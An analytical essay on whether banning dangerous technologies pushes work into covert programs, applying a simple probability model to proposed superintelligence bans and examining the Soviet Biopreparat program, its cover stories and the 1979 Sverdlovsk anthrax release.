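# Does suppressing dangerous technology create more dangerous secret programs? From Biopreparat to AI

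## The argument that suppression drives programs underground

Suppression here means any attempt to stop a program by coercion. Governments have used treaty bans, sanctions, export controls, sabotage and air strikes to suppress dangerous technologies. A common objection is that, even when a technology is dangerous, coercion makes matters worse because developers continue in secret, take fewer precautions and escape the scrutiny that a lawful program would face. On this view, suppression replaces a declared program, which is lawful and known to outsiders even if its details are confidential, with a covert program, whose operators hide its existence or true purpose from those who would stop it.

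Legislators now face this objection over artificial intelligence. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the senator's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain has a bill with the same aim. No government has yet enforced such a ban, so most evidence about its effects has to come from older programs, including the Soviet biological weapons effort and the secret nuclear work of several states.

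### Four claims

The objection sounds like one claim and contains four:

1. Pressure moves work into secrecy instead of ending it. The share of suppressed work that continues in secret is called displacement.
2. Secret work is less careful than declared work.
3. Secret work is harder for outsiders to monitor.
4. The total danger therefore rises.

Each of the four claims can fail separately. Displacement may be small if most of the engineers and investors find something legal to do. Secret work may be no more careless than declared work if the declared developers were already cutting corners to beat one another. The third claim is much weaker where outsiders could already see little of the declared program, even though it sounds close to a truism. The fourth does not follow from the other three, because a ban could drive some work underground, and make that work sloppier and harder to see,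 while still reducing the danger by ending so much other work.

### Who makes the argument about AI

The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave an early statement of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay written for an online debate about whether to pause AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander reproduced the essay's central list of predictions in *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate. The first prediction was that illegal labs would operate inside the pausing countries, use computing hardware abroad to avoid detection, and "presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". This prediction contains the first three claims of the argument. Belrose did not estimate how much AI work would move to such labs.

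Other items on the list describe relocation instead. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to leave for labs in countries without a pause, and expected those countries' governments to court AI investment in the hope of leaping ahead. The work would then move to a declared program under another government, so diplomats would know whom to talk to and export controls would have a known target. Relocation may well be a serious objection to a national pause, but it isn't evidence about hidden labs.

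In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. David Manheim replied that more countries would have done so without international cooperation. Monroe was comparing the outcome with complete success, while Manheim was comparing it with what would likely have happened otherwise, and most arguments about bans involve the same mismatch.

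A fuller version of the argument appeared in 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence and on research into more efficient AI algorithms. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addressed readers who take the danger seriously but do not think disaster is nearly certain. It raised three concerns. The ban might fail to stop superintelligence and only let an underground lab build it first. Companies that expected a ban might race harder to finish before it took effect. And a ban on publishing AI research might also hold back safety research, leaving the underground lab without knowledge it could otherwise have used.

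Much of the prominent opposition to a ban rests on other grounds. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called the bill too broad and said it would guarantee that the United States fell behind, though he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argued that a pause would let attackers erase cyber defenders' technological lead. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, appealed to scientific progress, national security and the freedom to innovate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the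 technology first, that AI brings great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. None of these four critics' reasons depends on hidden labs, so refuting the underground argument would not answer them.

### When suppression backfires

A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed that an effort to reduce some harm backfires when the effort itself leads to more of that harm than doing nothing would have. This definition can be turned into a test with simple arithmetic.

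Take a single declared project. Let r be the chance that it reaches a dangerous capability, and c the chance of catastrophe if it does. Left alone, the project carries a danger of r × c. Now suppose a government suppresses it. Let s be displacement, which for a single project amounts to the chance that it continues in secret, and let r′ and c′ be the same two chances for the covert version. Suppression raises the danger only if

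s × r′ × c′ > r × c

The first claim is about s, and the second is that c′ is larger than c. The third affects both r′ and c′, because outsiders who can't see a project can't interrupt it or point out its mistakes. But secrecy also usually makes r′ smaller than r, because a hidden project has to recruit and buy equipment quietly and do without most of the help that scientists get from reading one another's results.

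The numbers here are invented and only show how the parts interact. If r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the declared project has a danger of 0.09. Suppose the covert version succeeds less often (r′ = 0.4) but is three times as likely to end in catastrophe when it succeeds (c′ = 0.3).

| Assumption | s | r′ | c′ | Danger after suppression (0.09 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in ten continue in secret | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.036 |
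| Break-even | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Covert work nine times as likely to end badly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| Everything continues, but covert work rarely succeeds | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

In the first row the ban drives work underground, and the hidden work is much more dangerous once it succeeds, but the total danger still falls by more than half. With these values of r′ and c′, three quarters of the work would have to survive in secret before the ban increased the danger. In the third row the argument succeeds at modest displacement, but only because hidden work has become nine times as likely to end badly. In the last row the argument fails however much work moves underground. For the argument to hold, secret work must be less careful by enough to outweigh both the projects that stop and those that fail for lack of people and equipment.

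The same commenter reached a similar conclusion without symbols by asking how hard superintelligence is to build. If it takes enormous resources, a hidden lab will seldom manage it (r′ is low) and the ban plausibly works. If it is easy, r′ rises towards r, and a ban selects for builders who seek power, break norms and avoid transparency, which also raises c′. The two disagree about the ban in good part because the post's writer thinks superintelligence is relatively easy to achieve, while the commenter expects it to be resource-intensive.

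### What supporters of a ban reply

The campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to halt the training of the largest general AI models, concedes the risk. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it accepts that a rogue actor, perhaps a state, might develop AI in secret, and that a non-cooperative actor reaching superintelligence first would probably be a bad outcome. It then offers four reasons to expect this less often than critics suppose:

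- Tracking sales of GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train AI, would expose at least some hidden projects.
- The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of those chips tightly enough to keep them from uncooperative states.
- Groups other than states could probably not gather the resources in secret until at least a decade after the largest companies could have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work.
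- With no legal market for the product, the business incentive disappears.

The last of these would lower s, and the other three would mostly lower r′. None would change c′, so PauseAI does not answer the claim about carelessness and bets that hidden projects will be few and slow. That bet is reasonable while dangerous AI requires very large numbers of specialised chips. But this requirement may not last, and chip tracking would reveal little about a project that needs few chips. PauseAI proposes a pause threshold of 10^25 FLOP per training run (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), but admits on its own page that it cannot be certain the threshold is safe, because better data and algorithms can make smaller models much more capable.

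Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban algorithm research, but in *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they grant that some researchers might form an underground network. They expect illegality to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations from publishing clever new algorithms, and would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. The figure is a guess. It also measures the share of people deterred, when displacement should be measured by the research capacity of those who continue. One government with a national laboratory can have more capacity than thousands of deterred graduate students, and police have less power over governments than over anyone else.

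*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* makes a separate argument about governments, that a state which understood the danger would not want to cheat because the product would kill its own leaders too. It adds that monitoring and enforcement are necessary anyway, and that holding a determined state to the ban may require military force. But if understanding the danger is what keeps a state from cheating, the states that do cheat will be the ones that think the danger is small, and they are unlikely to spend much on precautions. Persuading most governments therefore lowers s but raises c′ among the few that remain.

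### Several developers, and the value of delay

Real bans cover more than one project. If the projects are independent and each has the same invented probabilities as before, the break-even point stays at 0.75. With five declared projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.38, and suppression at s = 0.3 lowers it to about 0.17.

This changes if the projects are in a race and whoever finishes first shuts the other out. Suppose a careful declared project leads a careless covert one that is already running, with the same chances as before. Without a ban, the leader contributes 0.09 to the danger. The covert project can succeed only in the one case in ten where the leader fails, which adds 0.012, for a total of 0.102. If a ban stops the leader completely but misses the covert project, the danger rises to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, even though the ban drove no one underground.

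This is the change-of-winner worry, and it is stronger than the displacement argument. It fits an observation in *Pause For Thought* that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. But it depends heavily on the assumption that a careful winner would protect everybody from the careless runner-up. If instead either project can cause a catastrophe whenever it arrives, a ban lowers the risk from about 0.20 to 0.12.

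A value for r′ also means little unless it covers a stated period. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a rogue actor might eventually subvert a ban, and ask how much time humanity can gain and what it can do with it. Suppose that over some decades r′ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, as high as for a declared project. At s = 0.3 and c′ = 0.3, the danger is then 0.081, and most of the benefit is gone. If safety researchers have meanwhile found methods that halve c′, the danger is about 0.04. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether that research continues during the ban and whether its results reach people in hiding, which is the LessWrong post's third worry.

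Delay carries risks that the inequality leaves out. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but he thought a century without AI carried an even larger chance of ruin from engineered pathogens or social decay. Chips also keep improving during a pause that covers only training, so developers may jump ahead when it ends. Someone who shares Alexander's pessimism about a world without AI could accept every number above and still want only a short pause.

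### The counterfactual

To show that suppression drove a program underground, one has to show that the program would have been less secret without it. People who argue from history often skip that step. They find a secret program that violated a ban and conclude that the ban made it secret. But states conceal weapons work for many reasons, including to preserve surprise in war. The United States built its first atomic bombs in deep secrecy, though no treaty forbade them. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat secretly worked on biological weapons while a treaty prohibited them, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the secrecy.

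The mistake can make a fall in danger look like a rise. Suppose again that a declared project (danger 0.09) and a covert one (0.12) exist side by side, and a ban ends the declared one. An observer who later discovers the covert project may think it is the declared project continued in secret, record complete displacement, and report that the danger rose from 0.09 to 0.12, when it actually fell from about 0.20 to 0.12.

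The surviving evidence is also skewed, and nobody knows in which direction. Historians can study only the covert programs that somebody eventually exposed, so they miss the best-hidden failures of suppression. They also miss many of its successes, because programs that officials quietly dropped under pressure or never dared to begin leave few traces.

To compare cases as different as a Soviet weapons laboratory and a company training AI models, the same four questions have to go to each:

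- Did pressure cause the secrecy? The order of events is the first thing to check. A program that was already hidden before the ban or the attack adds nothing to s.
- Did secrecy make the work less safe? The fair comparison is with declared work of the same kind in the same country, because a careless state may run careless laboratories in the open as well.
- How long did the program stay hidden, and from whom? Foreign intelligence services may know about a program for years before the public does, and a program that its opponents have found is one they can still act against.
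- What would have happened without the pressure? The program might have gone ahead in the open, gone ahead in secret all the same, or died for lack of money or interest.

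## Why the Soviet Union built Biopreparat under a ban

The Soviet Union's covert biological weapons program, the largest any country has run, violated an international treaty from 1975 until President Boris Yeltsin ordered its end in 1992. It employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main history of the subject. The order of events and the motives of the people involved both count against the idea that the ban produced the program.

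Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas published their history of the Soviet biological weapons program in 2012. Russia keeps its archives on the program closed, so they relied on interviews with about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and on dozens of other sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Even the managers among those scientists lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Every account of why the Soviet Union built Biopreparat under a ban is therefore partly inference.

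### Secret since 1928

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the program to 1928, when the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree ordering work on biological attack and defence. At the time, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using biological weapons in war, but no treaty prohibited possessing them.

Soviet leaders kept the early program secret to protect the country's image, even though possessing biological weapons was legal at the time. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that if enemies used gas or bacteria against the Soviet Union, it was fully prepared to use them too, on the aggressor's soil. The civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion. According to Zilinskas, the leadership wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons, and Voroshilov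 would have had no trouble if he had merely reserved the right to reply in kind.

No treaty prohibited the American program either, and although it kept many secrets, its scientists also published. Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the wartime program, described the field in a 1947 article and a 1949 book. Some Soviet weapons scientists later said that these two works did the most to persuade their government to expand its own program in the 1950s. American laboratories were still publishing a great deal in the 1960s. The Soviet Union had joined the Geneva Protocol and the United States had not, but both could legally possess the weapons. Yet the American program was partly open, which suggests that the almost complete secrecy of the Soviet one came mostly from the Soviet system.

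By the late 1960s the Soviet program had become so unproductive that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the later program. Many officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet biology was also recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of heredity the state backed until 1964 while banning the teaching of genetics. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

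### A decision taken during the treaty talks

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons program. American officials then destroyed the stockpiles and began converting the laboratories to other work. The Soviet leadership instead expanded its own program, which Zilinskas attributes mainly to two men.

One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties who became a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He probably learned from his wide contacts in the West that genetic engineering was coming, and he wanted the money to catch up. Several scientists who knew him said he had no personal interest in weapons but saw that they would get biology funded. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon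 and you'll get full support."

Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, told his debriefers that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov modeled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons program. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and knew its contents only from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

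The other man was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military's biological weapons work since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who wanted to close it. The prospect that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons gave him a new argument.

While this lobbying went on, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the ban.

| Date | Soviet program | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
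| 1969 | Stagnant, and some officers want it closed | Britain submits a draft in July |
| 1970 to early 1971 | Ovchinnikov sends his memorandum | Soviet diplomats oppose a separate biological treaty until March 1971, then submit their own draft |
| Late 1971 | Central Committee approves the expansion, on Leitenberg's dating | American and Soviet diplomats submit identical texts in August, and the UN General Assembly approves the treaty in December |
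| 1972 | Some accounts place the decision here | Governments sign in April |
| 1973 | Decrees set up a new military directorate | Not yet in force |
| 1975 | Government states that it has no biological weapons | Enters into force in March |

The sources disagree on when the Soviet Union made the decision. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his written testimony to a congressional committee, places it "precisely at the end of 1971". Zilinskas gives 1969 to 1971 in some passages and about 1972 in others. The founding date of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation at the centre of the new program, is also unclear. Zilinskas mentions a top-secret 1971 edict ordering its creation, but he also quotes the present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who dated the first of the governing decrees to 1973.

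If the earlier dates are right, Soviet leaders decided before the treaty text was agreed, while the later dates mean they were still building the organisation after they had signed. All of the dates fall before the treaty took effect. The ban could still have caused the decision, because by late 1971 Soviet leaders had helped to write it and knew exactly what was coming, so in principle they could have been reacting to it in advance.

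### What the treaty banned and what it left out

Governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also gave up the weapons and equipment for delivering them. The drafters could not simply list forbidden items because biology is dual-use. Vaccine makers and weapons makers use the same microbes and much of the same equipment, so a laboratory's legality depended on how much it made and for what purpose.

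The British draft of July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces in full, prohibited "research aimed at production" of biological weapons, expressly prohibited their use, and let a country that believed itself under biological attack ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The text that American and Soviet negotiators settled on in 1971 contained none of these provisions. In Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Joseph Godber called the result "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and warned that reopening the wording could endanger the whole treaty.

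Losing the research clause probably mattered less than it seems. The treaty still banned developing weapons, and a laboratory willing to lie about development would also have lied about research.

The British draft provided for investigations after a complaint, but not for on-site inspections to check that parties were keeping the agreement. Leitenberg writes that the two superpowers deleted provisions for on-site verification from the draft, but it had none. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president in 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. He explained in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that inspections could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Since biological weapons were also of doubtful use, every American agency accepted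 a complaints procedure as adequate.

British officials had reasoned similarly. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) said that it had never claimed to offer a verification system. It said that verifying that nobody was doing anything illegal anywhere was "obviously out of the question", but that an unverified ban was better than none. It also conceded that an investigation of secret production might fail because the evidence could be gone before investigators arrived.

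According to the lawyer Tuzmukhamedov's 2021 introduction to the convention for the United Nations, the final treaty gave a government that suspected a violation two options. It could consult the other party, or it could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Other arms treaties of the period had agencies to check compliance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America created its own agency. According to a historical note on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, several states regretted the lack of verification as soon as the negotiations ended in September 1971.

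### Biopreparat and its cover

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the program after 1972, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat. Seven or eight of the production plants were reserves that would start making agents only if the leadership expected a major war. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order.

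Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian organisation but answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the military side. The Soviet Union had a large legitimate industry making drugs and protein supplements from microbes, so another group of microbiology institutes did not stand out. Leitenberg's lecture slides at the University of Maryland (2013) describe the layers of cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of its work. Employees with some clearance were told a second legend, that the institute was working on defence against biological attack. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus research institute, that was 30 people out of 4,200. Domaradskij thought that anyone with a little experience could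 guess what the work was for.

Zilinskas writes that the biological weapons program had a higher classification than the nuclear weapons program because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal. This is the best support in this case for the idea that bans lead to secrecy.

### Why the leadership agreed

Zilinskas concludes that six factors lay behind the decision:

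1. The old program, however weak, gave its supporters an institution from which to argue for a new one.
2. The civilian biotechnology industry could supply a cover for Biopreparat.
3. Leading biologists persuaded members of the Politburo that the country needed genetic engineering for weapons, knowing that this was the surest way to get large sums for their field.
4. The armed forces were inclined to acquire any new military technology that appeared in the West, and under Leonid Brezhnev they had the money.
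5. The General Staff's comparison of Soviet strength with that of the United States and China suggested that advanced biological weapons might be decisive in some wars.
6. The program could very probably be kept secret.

The military case is the hardest to assess. Around 1970, Soviet planners believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China in 1969. Zilinskas suggests that planners might have imagined using disease against the survivors of a nuclear exchange, or against an enemy with far more people. When he and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists about the intended target, many named China. But Leitenberg points out that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. In his slides, he raises the possibility of an "acquisition program run amok", with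 huge research and production capacity and little idea of how to use it.

If that description is right, the scientists' desire for funding and the military's habit of imitation explain Biopreparat better than any war plan does. Brezhnev left most military detail to the defence ministry, so a persuasive general and a well-connected scientist faced little scrutiny. The ministry itself was unenthusiastic about the new direction and partly kept to its older methods, and the Soviet stockpile never contained genetically modified agents.

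Zilinskas's list does not include pressure from other countries, and the treaty is relevant only to the last item. Secrecy offered the chance to surprise an enemy with weapons it had not prepared for, but it ruled out deterrence, since nobody is deterred by a weapon they have not heard of. Once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it could no longer possess the weapons openly.

### American disinformation

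The United States may have added to Soviet leaders' suspicions. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. At first they wanted to mislead Soviet scientists about which chemical and biological agents the Americans were studying. After Nixon's announcement they also claimed that the United States was continuing an offensive biological program in secret. Other American agencies knew nothing about the operation until 1971, when the National Security Council learned of it. Officials shut it down by the middle of that year.

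The false messages were arriving while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff raised the possibility that American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, the operation may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never stopped.

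Two years after the book appeared, Leitenberg told Congress he believed the operation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed senior scientists and former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, and according to his slides, no informant had heard of the American messages. The Central Committee papers he had seen do not mention the messages either, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. The interviews are better evidence, though very few people had access to the original deliberations.

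The two views can be reconciled because the Soviet side had many other reasons for distrust. In August 1967, two years before Nixon's announcement, a secret decree had called for Soviet preparations to match the American program. That program had placed contracts with 73 educational institutions and 181 companies, so it was not absurd to suspect that the work had moved there. KGB officers told scientists in the weapons laboratories that the Americans were continuing the work, but offered no proof. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

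The FBI's false messages may have deceived the heads of Soviet intelligence too. Zilinskas thinks they knew better because they could see the raw reports, which would mean the disinformation fooled only people who were hearing the same story from their own side. But the raw reports included the false messages.

This disagreement matters little to the argument about suppression. If the messages had no effect, the program grew for domestic reasons. If they had some effect, it grew partly because Soviet leaders thought their rival was cheating, a suspicion that mutual inspections could have reduced.

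### Whether the ban drove the program underground

The Soviet program is not an example of displacement, in which pressure moves work into secrecy, because the work was secret from the start. The Soviet Union had hidden its biological weapons for more than four decades before it signed the treaty, and it was deciding to expand them when the only ban in force covered their use. There was no declared program, or even the prospect of one, for the treaty to drive into secrecy.

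It's also doubtful whether the treaty counts as serious suppression. It had no inspectors or penalties, and enforcement was left to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Its diplomats voluntarily dropped their opposition to a separate biological treaty in 1971, and according to Leitenberg's slides, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, considered the policy cynical deception.

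Without the treaty, the Soviet Union would most likely have built much the same weapons in much the same secrecy, as it had before. Nothing in the record suggests that its leaders planned an open program and hid it only because a ban was coming. Without a ban, they might have kept more of the work inside the defence ministry and felt less need for a civilian front, but even that is uncertain, since the scientists who lobbied for the program wanted the money to go to civilian institutes.

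The ban did raise the classification of the work, if Zilinskas is right, and it committed the government to an ongoing lie. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, the Soviet Union stated that it had no biological weapons. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print the provisions saying what it prohibited. Scientists at the military institutes learned of the treaty along with the assurance that the Americans were violating it, while Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about it. The ban therefore made an already covert program somewhat harder to see, which supports a weaker version of the third claim, that hidden work is harder to monitor.

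The usual argument also leaves out the advantage a state gains by secretly keeping a weapon that everyone else gives up. Leitenberg lists this among the likely Soviet motives. The opportunity came mainly from Nixon's decision, which the United States made alone and without asking for anything in return, but a treaty that bound other countries could only increase the advantage.

Any judgment of the ban should also consider its effect on those other countries, not just on the Soviet Union, its worst violator. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office letter of 1969 says that its writer could not imagine the superpowers using biological weapons on each other and was "much more interested in closing the option" for states without nuclear weapons, which might see disease as a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb. That required the superpowers to sign, because the other states would not join without them.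 The treaty may have stopped several biological weapons programs in those states or none, and the Soviet case can't settle which.

### A ban without verification

Leitenberg instead concludes from the case that, without verification, a state can cheat on a major arms treaty for 18 years. That fits the evidence better than the claim that the ban created the program. One of Zilinskas's six factors was the expectation that the program would stay secret, and the treaty did nothing to undermine that expectation.

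The negotiators of 1971 had good reason to doubt that inspections would work. Biological weapons work needs no rare material that inspectors could track, as they can track uranium, and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a treaty with inspections, leaving no ban at all.

Some evidence comes from the mid-1980s, when governments were negotiating a separate treaty on chemical weapons that would include site visits. According to Leitenberg's slides, the prospect of those visits led the Politburo to discuss the biological program in November 1986 and set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons. It had taken no comparable step in eleven years under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The defence ministry and Biopreparat then stretched the eighteen-month timetable into 1990.

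But the plan applied only to the stockpiles and filling lines, which would have been very hard to explain to a visitor. Advanced research continued in laboratories that already had a civilian cover story.

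## Accidents in the Soviet program and how it was exposed

The worst known accident in the Soviet program happened on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people some 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. At least 66 people died. Biopreparat, which had a civilian cover story, had no part in running the site. Leitenberg lists it among the Ministry of Defense's own institutes in slides he prepared for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The distinction matters because a military laboratory would have been closed to outsiders with or without a treaty, whereas the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat while the treaty's ban was coming into effect.

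### The victims and the wind

The Western press first reported the epidemic in early 1980, but no independent scientist reached Sverdlovsk until June 1992. By then, according to local medical officials, the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) instead reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, the names on graves, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths and 11 documented survivors.

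The team then worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, including survivors. Sixty lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six had jobs that might have taken them there, and a fourth was working temporarily in the district where most patients lived.

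Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to fix the date. They had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April and going home each evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, according to the city airport's records, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It blew that way in fewer than 2 percent of reports for the rest of the month. Farther along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres away.

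The addresses, class dates, weather records and dead sheep all indicate the same place and day, and the weather records came from an American archive that Soviet officials could not have edited. The conclusion is about as firm as a reconstruction after thirteen years can be. But Meselson and colleagues could not find out what work was being done at the compound or what went wrong. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later defected, blamed an air filter that workers had removed and not replaced, but his account is second-hand because he did not work at the site.

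### The tainted meat story

Soviet journals reported in 1980 that people had caught anthrax by eating contaminated meat or handling sick animals. In 1988 two Soviet physicians repeated this to specialists in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, with 64 deaths. The number of deaths was close to the truth, but the explanation of how people had become infected was a lie.

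The Soviet lie was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917 and animals were dying south of Sverdlovsk. Meselson and three of his later co-authors left the American meetings thinking that the physicians had made a plausible case, though it needed autopsy evidence. A piece printed directly before Meselson's 1988 article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* called on the next American administration to submit its charges to "thorough and objective review". Russian pathologists who had performed the autopsies provided the evidence that settled the matter. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson 1993) reported that the victims had inhaled the spores.

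Concealment probably led to more deaths in 1979, though nobody can say how many. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, and by then at least 14 people had died. The disease most often took nine or ten days to appear, and in one fatal case it took 43. A prompt warning would therefore have given doctors time to protect many of those downwind with antibiotics. More than two dozen of those who died did not fall ill until after 11 April, when doctors knew the disease was anthrax but were wrong about how it had spread.

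Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave their households preventive antibiotics, and clinics in the worst-hit district vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But some of the effort followed the false story about contaminated meat. Officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks, and the antibiotics went to patients' families, although anthrax does not normally spread between people. Eighteen of the known patients worked at one ceramics factory in the path of the wind, where their coworkers had breathed the same air, unlike patients' families across town.

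Military personnel took little or no part in the medical work. They may not have realised what had happened, since officials at the compound later said they knew of no escape. If they did know, they withheld the information the doctors most needed.

The cover-up also made it harder to learn from the accident. The KGB held the records and the official cause was a bad batch of meat, so other laboratories had no published account of the failure to study. Officials also concealed misconduct inside the program. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a scientist stole a dangerous strain from the Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1984 and took it to his new job at a Biopreparat institute because he wanted to earn a doctorate with it. Tests identified the strain, but senior officials reportedly covered up the theft.

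### Whether illegality made the work less safe

A ban could make laboratories more careless by cutting them off from outside inspectors and safety specialists. It could also make governments less willing to admit accidents. The Soviet record contains little evidence about the effect on carelessness and more about the effect on governments' willingness to admit accidents.

Four incidents before and after the treaty took effect in March 1975 allow a rough comparison:

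| Date | Incident | Was possessing the weapons illegal? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Plague in Moscow | No | 3 |
| 1971 | Smallpox at Aralsk | No | 3 |
| 1979 | Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Yes | At least 66 |
| 1988 | Marburg virus at Vector | Yes | 1 |

A researcher caught plague in a laboratory at Saratov and travelled to Moscow, where he and two others died. He was working on a vaccine, so it is debatable whether the case belongs to the weapons program.

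The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, in Kazakhstan, reportedly came from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice it. If this is right, the program released a contagious disease into the open air a year before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which looks at least as reckless as anything known from the years when the program was illegal.

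Vector belonged to Biopreparat, so the 1988 death is the only one of the four at an institute created under the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) relates Alibek's account that a scientist died while trying to turn the Marburg virus into a weapon, and that the program later made a weapon from the strain found in his body. It also notes that some American experts have challenged Alibek's claims.

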